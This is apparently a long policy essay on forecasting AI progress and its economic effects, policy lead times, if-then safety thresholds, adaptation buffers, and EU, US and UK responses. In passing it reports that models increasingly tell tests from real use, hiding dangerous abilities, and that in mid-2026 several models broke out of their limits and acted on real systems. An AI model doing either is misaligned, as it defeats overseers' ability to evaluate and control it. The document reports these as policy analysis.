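The largest comparison of forecasts about the economy, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists earned $100 an hour. Respondents first forecast how the American economy would develop, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

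| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet the group's median growth forecast was barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists reasoned that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars will hold growth back.

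Even if progress was rapid, the economists expected changes within the range of American history. They forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or some ten million jobs. They expected unemployment of 6%, far below Amodei's figure. They were much less sure of these forecasts than of their main ones. Their typical 80% range for growth around 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

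Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. This is the best support for treating capability and effects as separate questions, because it implies that a perfect forecast of every benchmark would leave much of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

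These forecasts have weaknesses too. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though the researchers adjusted for this. A deeper problem is that the economists relied on precedent. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, but there is also no precedent for an economy with machines that could do most jobs.

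The public's growth forecasts may also understate the effect people expect AI to have. When asked directly, people forecast growth of 2.4%, while the public's expectations of AI at work in Anthropic's survey implied 5.4%. The samples and methods differ, but people probably don't connect the hours they expect AI to save with the growth of the whole economy. They may forecast ordinary growth out of habit rather than because they think AI will matter little.

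### Small effects and late effects

If AI's effects always trailed its capabilities by five years, the effects in 2026 would reflect the AI of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Small effects in 2026 would not be evidence against large effects in 2031, because a constant delay postpones effects without making them smaller. Small effects today are evidence of small effects later only if the obstacles that cause them will remain when AI is much better.

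Radiology is the clearest example of a lasting obstacle. Ten years after Hinton's prediction, better AI has not made radiologists unnecessary. At the opposite extreme, AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics only this year, so nobody could expect university hiring to have responded yet.

Software lies between the two. It has adopted AI quickly and few regulations slow it down, but employment studies may not yet show any large loss of jobs that today's tools cause. Most of them describe firms using much weaker tools, since the longest time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that even instant and perfect code-writing would change little from now on, since people will still decide what to build and take responsibility for it. Employment over the next few years will test that prediction.

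The growth of AI use is a better guide to its coming economic effects than the current level of use. If AI saves a quarter of the time on the work it assists, the share of work it assists must rise by about four percentage points a year to add one point to annual productivity growth. Todd's forecast that this share will reach 12% by 2027 would mean a rise of about six points from the end of 2025. Productivity normally grows by roughly 2% a year, so an increase of that size would start to be noticeable.

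Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a sudden change, such as AI that improves itself, could overturn their framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends it as correct until then. They doubt that such a change is near, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in one of their tests. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic is evidence against this view.

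AI that improves itself wouldn't remove every obstacle at once. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation, however quickly AI finds a promising drug. A forecast of slow change in medicine could be right even if AI's abilities doubled every month, unless regulators found a faster way to test drugs.

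## How a forecasting error becomes a late law or a late adaptation

A wrong forecast does no harm until somebody relies on it. A labour ministry that expects AI to take over most clerical work in 2040 may wait until the mid-2030s to expand retraining, and a clerk who expects the same may put off a course. If AI gets there in 2032, both will be late. The argument that slow forecasts lead to late measures has four premises:

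1. Forecasts of AI capability run slow.
2. Governments, firms and workers use those forecasts to decide when to start preparing.
3. Their measures take a long time to put in place.
4. Being late costs more than being early.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that some measures will be late. Under premise 4, being late is worse than being early, so anyone unsure of the date should aim early.

Forecasts have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and its revenue, but not all forecasts have been too slow. A government that had planned around Elon Musk's would have acted too early. Forecasts can also affect the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. If enough people believed a forecast of slow progress, it could therefore slow AI down and become more accurate, though the slow forecasts about mathematics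 have still been wrong.

### Whether forecasts decide when people act

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave Americans different dates for AI replacing workers, also tested whether earlier dates make the public want more preparation. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the 2,440 participants read a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no date if they were in the control group. They then said how strongly they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation and public funding for retraining.

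Earlier dates did not raise support for any of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

This is weaker evidence against the second premise than it seems. UC Merced reports that the forecasts only slightly changed participants' estimates of when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a message they mostly didn't accept. Someone who believed the 2026 date might have wanted retraining at once.

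Menon and Zhang also asked whether people supported a policy, not when it should start. A person who favours a basic income because it seems fair will give the same answer for 2026 and 2060. The answers date from March 2024, and the study didn't follow people over time, so it can't show how opinions change as predictions come true.

Information has changed people's plans or attitudes in other experiments. German workers who learned how automatable their occupation was said they were more likely to retrain, and Americans who received help with forecasting coronavirus cases became more supportive of distancing. Both groups learned about a danger close to them and had an obvious response available. Neither experiment measured what people did afterwards.

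Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance. No single AI milestone has changed policy dramatically either, although AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on benchmarks that researchers had expected to last for years.

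If officials ignore forecasts, better forecasts won't produce earlier laws. Work on a law will begin only after the technology has arrived, so the law will be late, possibly later than if officials had used a poor forecast.

### Lead times

Some measures take much longer to put in place than others. An AI company can add a filter to a model in weeks. According to Sarma and colleagues, funding more generous unemployment insurance, building up retraining programmes and creating benefits that workers can carry between jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work. They add that governments can wait for signs of job losses before activating such schemes, but need to build them beforehand.

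A government can shorten a lead time by spending more, or by preparing a law in advance and leaving only the final vote for later.

### How late a measure will be

Suppose that a capability arrives on date A, that planners had forecast a later date F, and that a measure has a lead time of L months. The forecasting error E is F − A. Planners who want the measure in force by F start work at F − L. If the capability hasn't arrived by then, they finish on schedule at F, which is E months late. If it arrives before they were due to start, they begin immediately and finish at A + L, which is L months late. The delay is whichever is smaller:

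delay = min(E, L)

A 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is roughly 7.4 doublings from the one-hour horizon of March 2025. At the seven-month doubling time METR had estimated by then, AI would reach it 52 months later, in July 2029. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, AI would reach it after 27 months, in June 2027. If the faster rate holds, the forecast based on the slower one is 25 months too late.

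| Lead time | Work starts | Measure takes effect | Months late | Months late with a perfect forecast in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | June 2027 | December 2027 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 months | June 2027 | June 2028 | 12 | 0 |
| 24 months | June 2027 | June 2029 | 24 | 0 |
| 36 months | July 2026 | July 2029 | 25 | 9 |

The 36-month measure would have been nine months late even if someone had known the right date in March 2025 and started that day. The slow forecast accounts for the other 16 months of the delay.

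Better forecasts mainly help with slow measures. Reducing the error from 25 months to ten would bring a measure that takes 36 months forward by 15 months, but it wouldn't speed up one that takes six months. Halving the lead time would help with both. The six-month measure would be three months late instead of six, and the 36-month measure would be 18 months late instead of 25.

The 25-month error is probably a little too large. At 3.6 months per doubling, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to 47 hours by November 2026, but METR's highest estimate that month was 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from there, it reaches 167 hours in about September 2027, which makes the error 22 months.

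Planners can also revise their forecasts. In November 2026, even a planner who still assumed a seven-month doubling time would have calculated that 27 hours would become 167 by the middle of 2028, about a year earlier than the original forecast. This revision would have cut the error to about nine months. It would have helped with measures that had not begun, but the 36-month measure would have been under way since July.

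The formula also depends on planners noticing the capability as soon as it arrives. If they notice R months late, the delay becomes the smaller of E and R + L. A six-month measure could be up to 18 months late if officials took a year to agree that the capability existed. Sarma and colleagues note that people contest the significance of each new capability as it appears, so such disagreements are likely.

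A measure may be less late than it seems if it has to be ready for AI's effects rather than for the capability itself. If employers took three years to reorganise around the 167-hour horizon, a retraining scheme that was 25 months late for the capability would still open 11 months before the job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such gaps between capability and effects to last for decades. For cyberattacks, the gap might last only until an attacker gets hold of the model.

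### The costs of being early and late

Preparing too late is worse than preparing too early in some cases but not in others. Sarma and colleagues compare the two errors. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could release dangerous models without safeguards, and regulators would have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have spent money on technical staff and testing sooner than it needed to, but both are useful anyway.

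Early rules can burden start-ups more than large companies, obstruct openly shared models, hold back AI tools that defend against attacks and discourage research. Officials are likely to underrate these harms because they are spread out and hard to see. Nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted, for example. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

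The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar objection, using nuclear weapons as an example. Stopping their spread has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. The effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

### Choosing a date to be ready

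A planner who has a range of possible arrival dates can work out which one to aim for. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs c, each year of being late costs k, and p is the probability that the capability will have arrived by the planned date. Moving the plan back by a year saves c if the capability hasn't arrived, and costs k if it has. The expected saving is (1 − p)c and the expected cost is pk. The best date is the one at which they are equal:

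p = c / (c + k)

If both mistakes do equal harm, p is one half and the planner should aim for the median date. If being a year late does three times as much harm as being a year early, p is one quarter.

LEAP's spring 2026 survey provides dates for this rule. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

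With those dates, a planner who thinks a year of being late is three times as bad as a year of being early should be ready by 2039, eleven years before the median. If the measure takes five years to put in place, work should start in 2034. A planner who thinks the reverse should aim for 2065.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, so the 20% chance that it doesn't moves them later. A 25% chance overall corresponds to a 31% chance given arrival by 2100, and interpolating linearly between the experts' dates puts that at about 2042. Multiplying medians from two questions is approximate, but the adjustment is small.

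A bigger problem is that experts' dates have often been too late. The rule can't correct that, so a planner who thinks all the panel's dates are five years too late should subtract five years from each. The panel's definition also describes an AI that outperforms top professionals in every occupation. An AI that does most of the work in a single occupation, such as translation, could arrive long before that, and translators need a plan for the earlier date.

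The rule also assumes that each year of delay does the same harm, which fits unemployment better than catastrophes. If an attack could happen as soon as a capability appears, most of the loss may come at once, and being one year late could be almost as bad as being ten years late. In that case, a planner should be ready once the chance of the capability arriving in the next year exceeds the yearly cost of readiness divided by the loss from being unprepared.

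Suppose readiness costs $1 billion a year and being caught unprepared would cost $100 billion. A planner should then be ready once the yearly chance of the event reaches 1%. LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, an average of 1.7% a year from 2026. So the planner should be ready very soon, or already, even though the median date is 2050.

### Knowing too little early and acting too slowly late

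A government could not decide what to do from an AI capability's arrival date alone, even if the forecast were perfect, because capability forecasts contain little information about harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. A society can easily control a new technology before people depend on it, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, control is slow and expensive.

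Collingridge's best-known sentence begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that later writers often quote the dilemma but pay less attention to his proposed solutions. These included keeping several technologies available so that society doesn't depend on one, managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and choosing decisions that are easy to correct. A system made of many small units leaves more options than one with a few very large units that need specialised infrastructure.

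*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why people learn about a technology's effects late. Early versions are still changing, and their effects show only after companies have scaled them up and people have built them into their lives. For AI, this suggests that a hospital should be able to replace its diagnostic system without rebuilding its records, and that a law should be easy to amend.

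Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which law changes too slowly to keep up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) says the pacing problem makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. Suppose a law takes 36 months to write and bring into force. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 35-fold in that time. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow about a thousandfold, from one hour to roughly six months of full-time work. Growth might not last that long, but the drafters can't assume it will end sooner.

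The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act before they have evidence, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave people exposed to harm. Researchers need time to collect data on AI's effects, and by the time they publish, companies have released newer models. The report considers a plateau, continued growth and dramatic acceleration in AI capabilities all plausible by 2030.

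A better forecast would help with some of these three problems more than others. It would help with the pacing problem by giving a slow legislature an earlier start. It would help less with Collingridge's dilemma, because even someone who knew that AI would be able to do a month-long programming task in 2027 wouldn't know how that would affect software firms.

### Commitments that depend on test results

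One way to rely less on forecasts is to promise a specific response if a model gets a certain test result. An AI company might commit to restricting a model if tests show it can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, whether that happens in 2026 or 2036. Such promises are called if-then commitments. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks commonly list dangerous capabilities that trigger extra protection.

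With a trigger, a forecasting error no longer adds to the delay, but noticing the capability and responding to it still take time. A trigger works best when the response is ready beforehand, as it was in a case described in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and the model completed it in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as having "high" cyber capability, added safeguards, and set up a programme for trusted users.

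Two weeks earlier, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. Anthropic's policy contained no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version had put off setting one, and the version published in February had dropped the category. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its policy didn't require any when the model passed this test. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would have required stronger safeguards for both models, since it covers any model that completes the simulation at all within a set computing budget.

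Companies can also withdraw commitments. Anthropic's first policy required it to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Firstpost reported that the new version dropped the commitment to pause and that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation across the industry.

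The competition argument has some force, since a company that pauses alone loses customers while its rivals continue. But a voluntary commitment matters most when it is expensive to keep, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to drop it. Companies have also kept earlier promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

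The wording of a threshold can also leave room for dispute. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and found it hard to say with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed the lower one. It said many models already passed the higher one on a literal reading, but that this reading missed the danger it had in mind. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its own "high" threshold in biology, but treated the model as if it did. That approach reduces the risk of acting late, but it will restrict some models unnecessarily.

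Google's threshold for cyberattacks is based on expected harm, while OpenAI's is based on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google's. A harm threshold is closer to what people care about, but a company would have to estimate the harm before releasing the model. A capability threshold is easier to test.

Tests can also miss capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which could allow a dangerous ability to go undetected. If that happens, the trigger doesn't fire, and the company may believe the model is safe.

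For such reasons, Sarma and colleagues recommend that certain results prompt governments to reconsider their plans, but oppose using indicators to trigger action automatically. Examples of such results are an AI completing several-week software projects without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. This approach leaves room for judgement, but it also lets officials decide not to act.

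### Monitoring and adaptation buffers

More frequent monitoring helps officials notice new capabilities sooner. At 3.6 months per doubling, a measure grows about tenfold between yearly assessments but only about 21% between monthly ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, including time horizons, results on private benchmarks and researchers' reports of how much AI helps them. They consider AI's contribution to AI research especially important, but only the companies can measure it well, and each may fear that sharing the figures will help competitors or attract regulators.

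Governments can track disruption to jobs by watching wages, layoffs and productivity, which works if the disruption takes years. If AI quickly automated many kinds of office work, people would lose their jobs faster than a government could expand retraining, and there might be too few new jobs to retrain for.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggests in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* using the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone else. She calls this period an adaptation buffer. The first model with some dangerous skill may need an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls fast, and something similar can often run on a powerful gaming chip within a couple of years.

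Keeping the skill from criminals permanently would therefore require ever more intrusive controls. Nuclear weapons don't require such escalating controls because making them still takes material that is hard to produce. Toner would instead use the buffer to prepare. Power grid operators could overhaul their security, software firms could build defences using the leading models, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

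A buffer of B months reduces the delay by B months. Suppose a skill reaches criminals nine months after the first leading model has it, and a government starts building a defence when the skill first appears. If the defence takes six months, the government will finish three months early. If it takes 36 months, the government will finish 27 months late.

Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay the release of openly available models with the same skill, or they can detect sooner that models are close to acquiring it, for example by testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. The second way still requires forecasting, but forecasting one specific skill a year or so ahead is easier than forecasting general AI decades ahead.

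Toner doubts that this would be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several dangers appeared within a few years. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner also doesn't expect the approach to work against an AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. Controlling who builds a capability gets harder as the number of developers grows, and such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. Adaptation is useful no matter when the capability spreads, though protective equipment expires and security systems need updating in the meantime.

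### Rules written for the wrong technology

The strongest reason not to act early is that lawmakers may misjudge what the technology will look like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training methods applied after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A rule that identified dangerous models only by the computing power used in their main training run would have worked better in 2023 than it would now.

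The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rules tailored to a particular technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent. On this view, established law rarely needs to change for a new technology, because its strength comes from being general and stable. For example, a court can already punish fraud whether the criminal uses a letter or a chatbot.

General legal rules mostly let courts punish harm after it has happened, which is a poor way to handle the release of a pathogen. They also don't train translators for new work or give regulators staff who can test a model.

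Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a law becoming outdated by writing rules about outcomes. Some recent American laws define catastrophic risk by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, which doesn't depend on how AI systems work. But officials still need a technical measure to decide which companies must check for catastrophic risk, and that measure can become outdated even if the definition doesn't.

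Policymakers can also make early rules easier to undo by adding an expiry date or a fixed review. Under the planning rule, reducing the harm from acting too early justifies acting sooner. If each year late does three times as much harm as each year early, the planner should aim for the date by which there is a 25% chance of arrival. If an expiry date halved the harm of each early year, the target would fall to a 14% chance, which LEAP's experts would put some years before 2039.

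## What policymakers expected and when they acted

Legislators and officials have rarely recorded forecasts of AI progress, although planning a measure for a particular date requires one. Surveys usually ask them how AI will affect society or who should regulate it, and official plans usually set deadlines for measures but give no dates for advances in the technology. Most of their expectations therefore can't be checked against what happened. Their decisions give some clues, but a law can be late for many reasons besides a forecast of slow progress.

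### What surveys have asked

The most detailed survey is of local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, after ChatGPT's release, using the same questions. Most questions were about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. For example, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their area and 17% expected it to add them. AI could reduce a town's jobs by 2050 whether it improved quickly or slowly, so these answers reveal little about how fast officials expected it to improve.

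When asked, 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 30% thought it likely. Many of the 57% may have been wrong, since Boston and some other places already had AI policies and American states passed 14 AI laws in 2023. But "the next few years" has no end date, and a small township might have had no decisions about AI to make.

Other surveys reveal even less about how fast policymakers expected AI to progress, because someone who expected human-level AI next year could have given the same answers as someone who expected it in 2080. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that in June 2023, 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it would mean for people and society. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports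 that 57% of congressional aides polled wanted a mixture of federal and state rules. Hawkins's *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier.

One recent survey, by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, did ask for dates. Of the 350 national-security specialists invited to take part between April and July 2026, 111 did. Their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). LEAP's median expert gave 2050 in spring 2026, though for a more demanding definition that included a limit on cost.

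These 111 people aren't representative of officials in general. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Although 87% had worked for the US government at some point, the researchers didn't publish separate dates for serving officials, former officials and academics.

In their written answers, almost all respondents agreed that the national-security community underestimates the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Yet their own dates were early, which is puzzling if they are typical of that community. They may be unusual, they may wrongly assume that their colleagues expect less than they do, or their institutions may move slowly even when the people in them expect fast progress. Their other answers fit the last explanation best, since 59% named the speed of response as one of the biggest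 gaps in defending against AI threats, and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.

### What legislators have said in public

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a review posted on the forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's Claude to search for statements about AI by members of Congress. It found no substantial quotations from 151 of them. Among the rest, awareness of AGI was not widespread and did not divide along party lines. It highlighted a few members, such as Ted Lieu, a computer-science graduate who said in July 2025 that the era of AI agents was beginning. However, a member's awareness of AGI does not show how soon they expected it, and members who never mentioned it may still have had a view on it.

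Policymakers can worry about AI without expecting it to advance by a particular date. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes members of a congressional subcommittee taking turns to share their concerns in April 2026. Several of these concerns were about things AI could already do, such as making pornographic images that resemble real people.

One of the few dated statements comes from the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. In a debate on 3 February 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". This roughly matched AI researchers' median forecast in 2023, which put human-level AI in 2047. But experts have often predicted dates that were too late, and here a legislator was passing their forecasts on to Parliament. The peer then turned to a more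 immediate concern, helping small British AI companies win government contracts.

Ministers have been more careful. In December 2025 the British government told Parliament that the possibility of AGI must be taken seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government gave no date, so its statement can never be proved wrong.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That argument makes most sense to people who expect AI to matter soon, but they needn't have a particular year in mind.

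### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their use, with bans on some practices and a "high-risk" category for uses such as hiring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, added a chapter on these models during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable, the final version appeared in July 2024.

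General-purpose models already existed when the Commission omitted them from its proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months earlier. The Commission seems to have underestimated how widely people would use such models, rather than what the models could do. The Council noticed the gap before ChatGPT drew attention to it, and the position it adopted a week after ChatGPT's release already covered general-purpose systems.

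The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission could not fine the companies that provide those models until 2 August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Rules for high-risk uses were also due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In mid-2026 the Parliament and the Council postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The main official reason was a lack of technical standards, which are meant to tell companies how to comply. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026.

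Politics also played a part. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the amendment focused on simplification, lighter burdens and Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this problem.

The same amendment added new bans, including one on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, it also restricts intimate deepfakes made without the subject's consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about six months after legislators agreed on them. The EU can therefore act quickly when the harm is clear and a ban doesn't depend on new technical standards.

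### American orders, pledges and agreements

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, President Biden ordered AI companies to share the results of safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

By spring 2026 the Trump administration had drafted an executive order for a similar review, which would have given the government up to 90 days with an advanced model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The White House had invited AI executives to the signing, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but Trump postponed it in late May. PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay to objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Trump signed the order on 2 June with the period cut to 30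 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), taking part is voluntary, and agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. Even so, Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order as a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first given companies relative freedom.

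In July and August, several AI models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It left open the possibility that these steps would become law "over time".

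It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

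Education policy has moved at a similar pace. Trump signed an order on AI education in April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and created a task force to find private partners. That June, more than 60 organisations pledged to provide schools with money, teaching materials and training over the next four years, according to the White House (2025). The pledge does not include a forecast of what AI will be able to do when the four years end in 2029. If time horizons keep growing as fast as they have since June 2025, lessons written in the first year may be out of date well before then.

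### Britain's choice to wait for other countries

In spring 2023 the British government published a white paper that promised "a pro-innovation approach" and left AI to existing regulators. By February 2025 the public wanted far stricter rules than the government did, according to a poll reported in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025).

On 30 November 2026 Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in a speech that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain will seek an international agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles first.

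Burnham apparently expects very fast progress, yet he has chosen a route that delays a national law. One reason to do so is that a British law alone would do little about models that American and Chinese companies build. An international agreement could do more, but it depends on governments that may not want one.

### From capability to measure

The table compares when a capability or event appeared with when governments responded.

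| Measure | Capability or event | Proposed | Takes effect | Time from event to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Added to the 2021 proposal during negotiations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 32 months, or 44 with fines |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Already in use by 2021 | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | More than 6 years |
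| Biden's order on sharing test results | ChatGPT, November 2022 | October 2023 | Order signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 11 months to signing |
| US order on AI education | ChatGPT, November 2022 | April 2025 | Pledged resources from June 2025 | 31 months |
| US early access to models | Mythos Preview completes a simulated network attack, April 2026 | May 2026 | Voluntary scheme due August 2026 | 4 months |
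| US accord | Models break out of tests, July 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 | 5 to 6 months |
| UK call for an international agreement | AI speeds up AI research, 2026 | November 2026 | No date | Unknown |

The starting dates are debatable. If the count starts at GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT, the EU's rules for general-purpose models came about five years late. The administration also may not have written its June order in response to Mythos.

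Still, the American measures that took months rely on companies' cooperation or a president's signature, while the EU's legislation took years. The quick measures are also easier to undo. Biden's order was revoked within 15 months. Even quick measures can lag behind the technology. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would slightly more than double between the signing of the accord and the January deadline.

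### Whether misjudged pace caused the delays

A better forecast in 2021 would have done little to speed up the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, although they are the best case for blaming a forecast for late action. The Commission left these rules out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. If it had included them, they would have gone through the same negotiations as the rest of the Act, which finished in 2024. A better forecast might have avoided some argument in the last months of the talks.

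The Act's chapter on general-purpose models took effect 51 months after the original proposal. At that pace, the Commission would have had to propose such rules in August 2018, two months after OpenAI published its first GPT model, to have them in force when ChatGPT came out. No reasonable forecast would have justified a proposal that early. The lead time in the delay formula was so long that shortening it would have reduced the delay more than improving the forecast.

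The postponement of the high-risk rules has even less to do with forecasts. Everyone already knew the law was coming, but the standards bodies were late and politicians worried about competitiveness. This is ordinary legislative delay, which also happens in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that a bill from an individual MP, such as Alex Sobel's bill to prevent superintelligent AI, rarely becomes law because Parliament has too little time for it.

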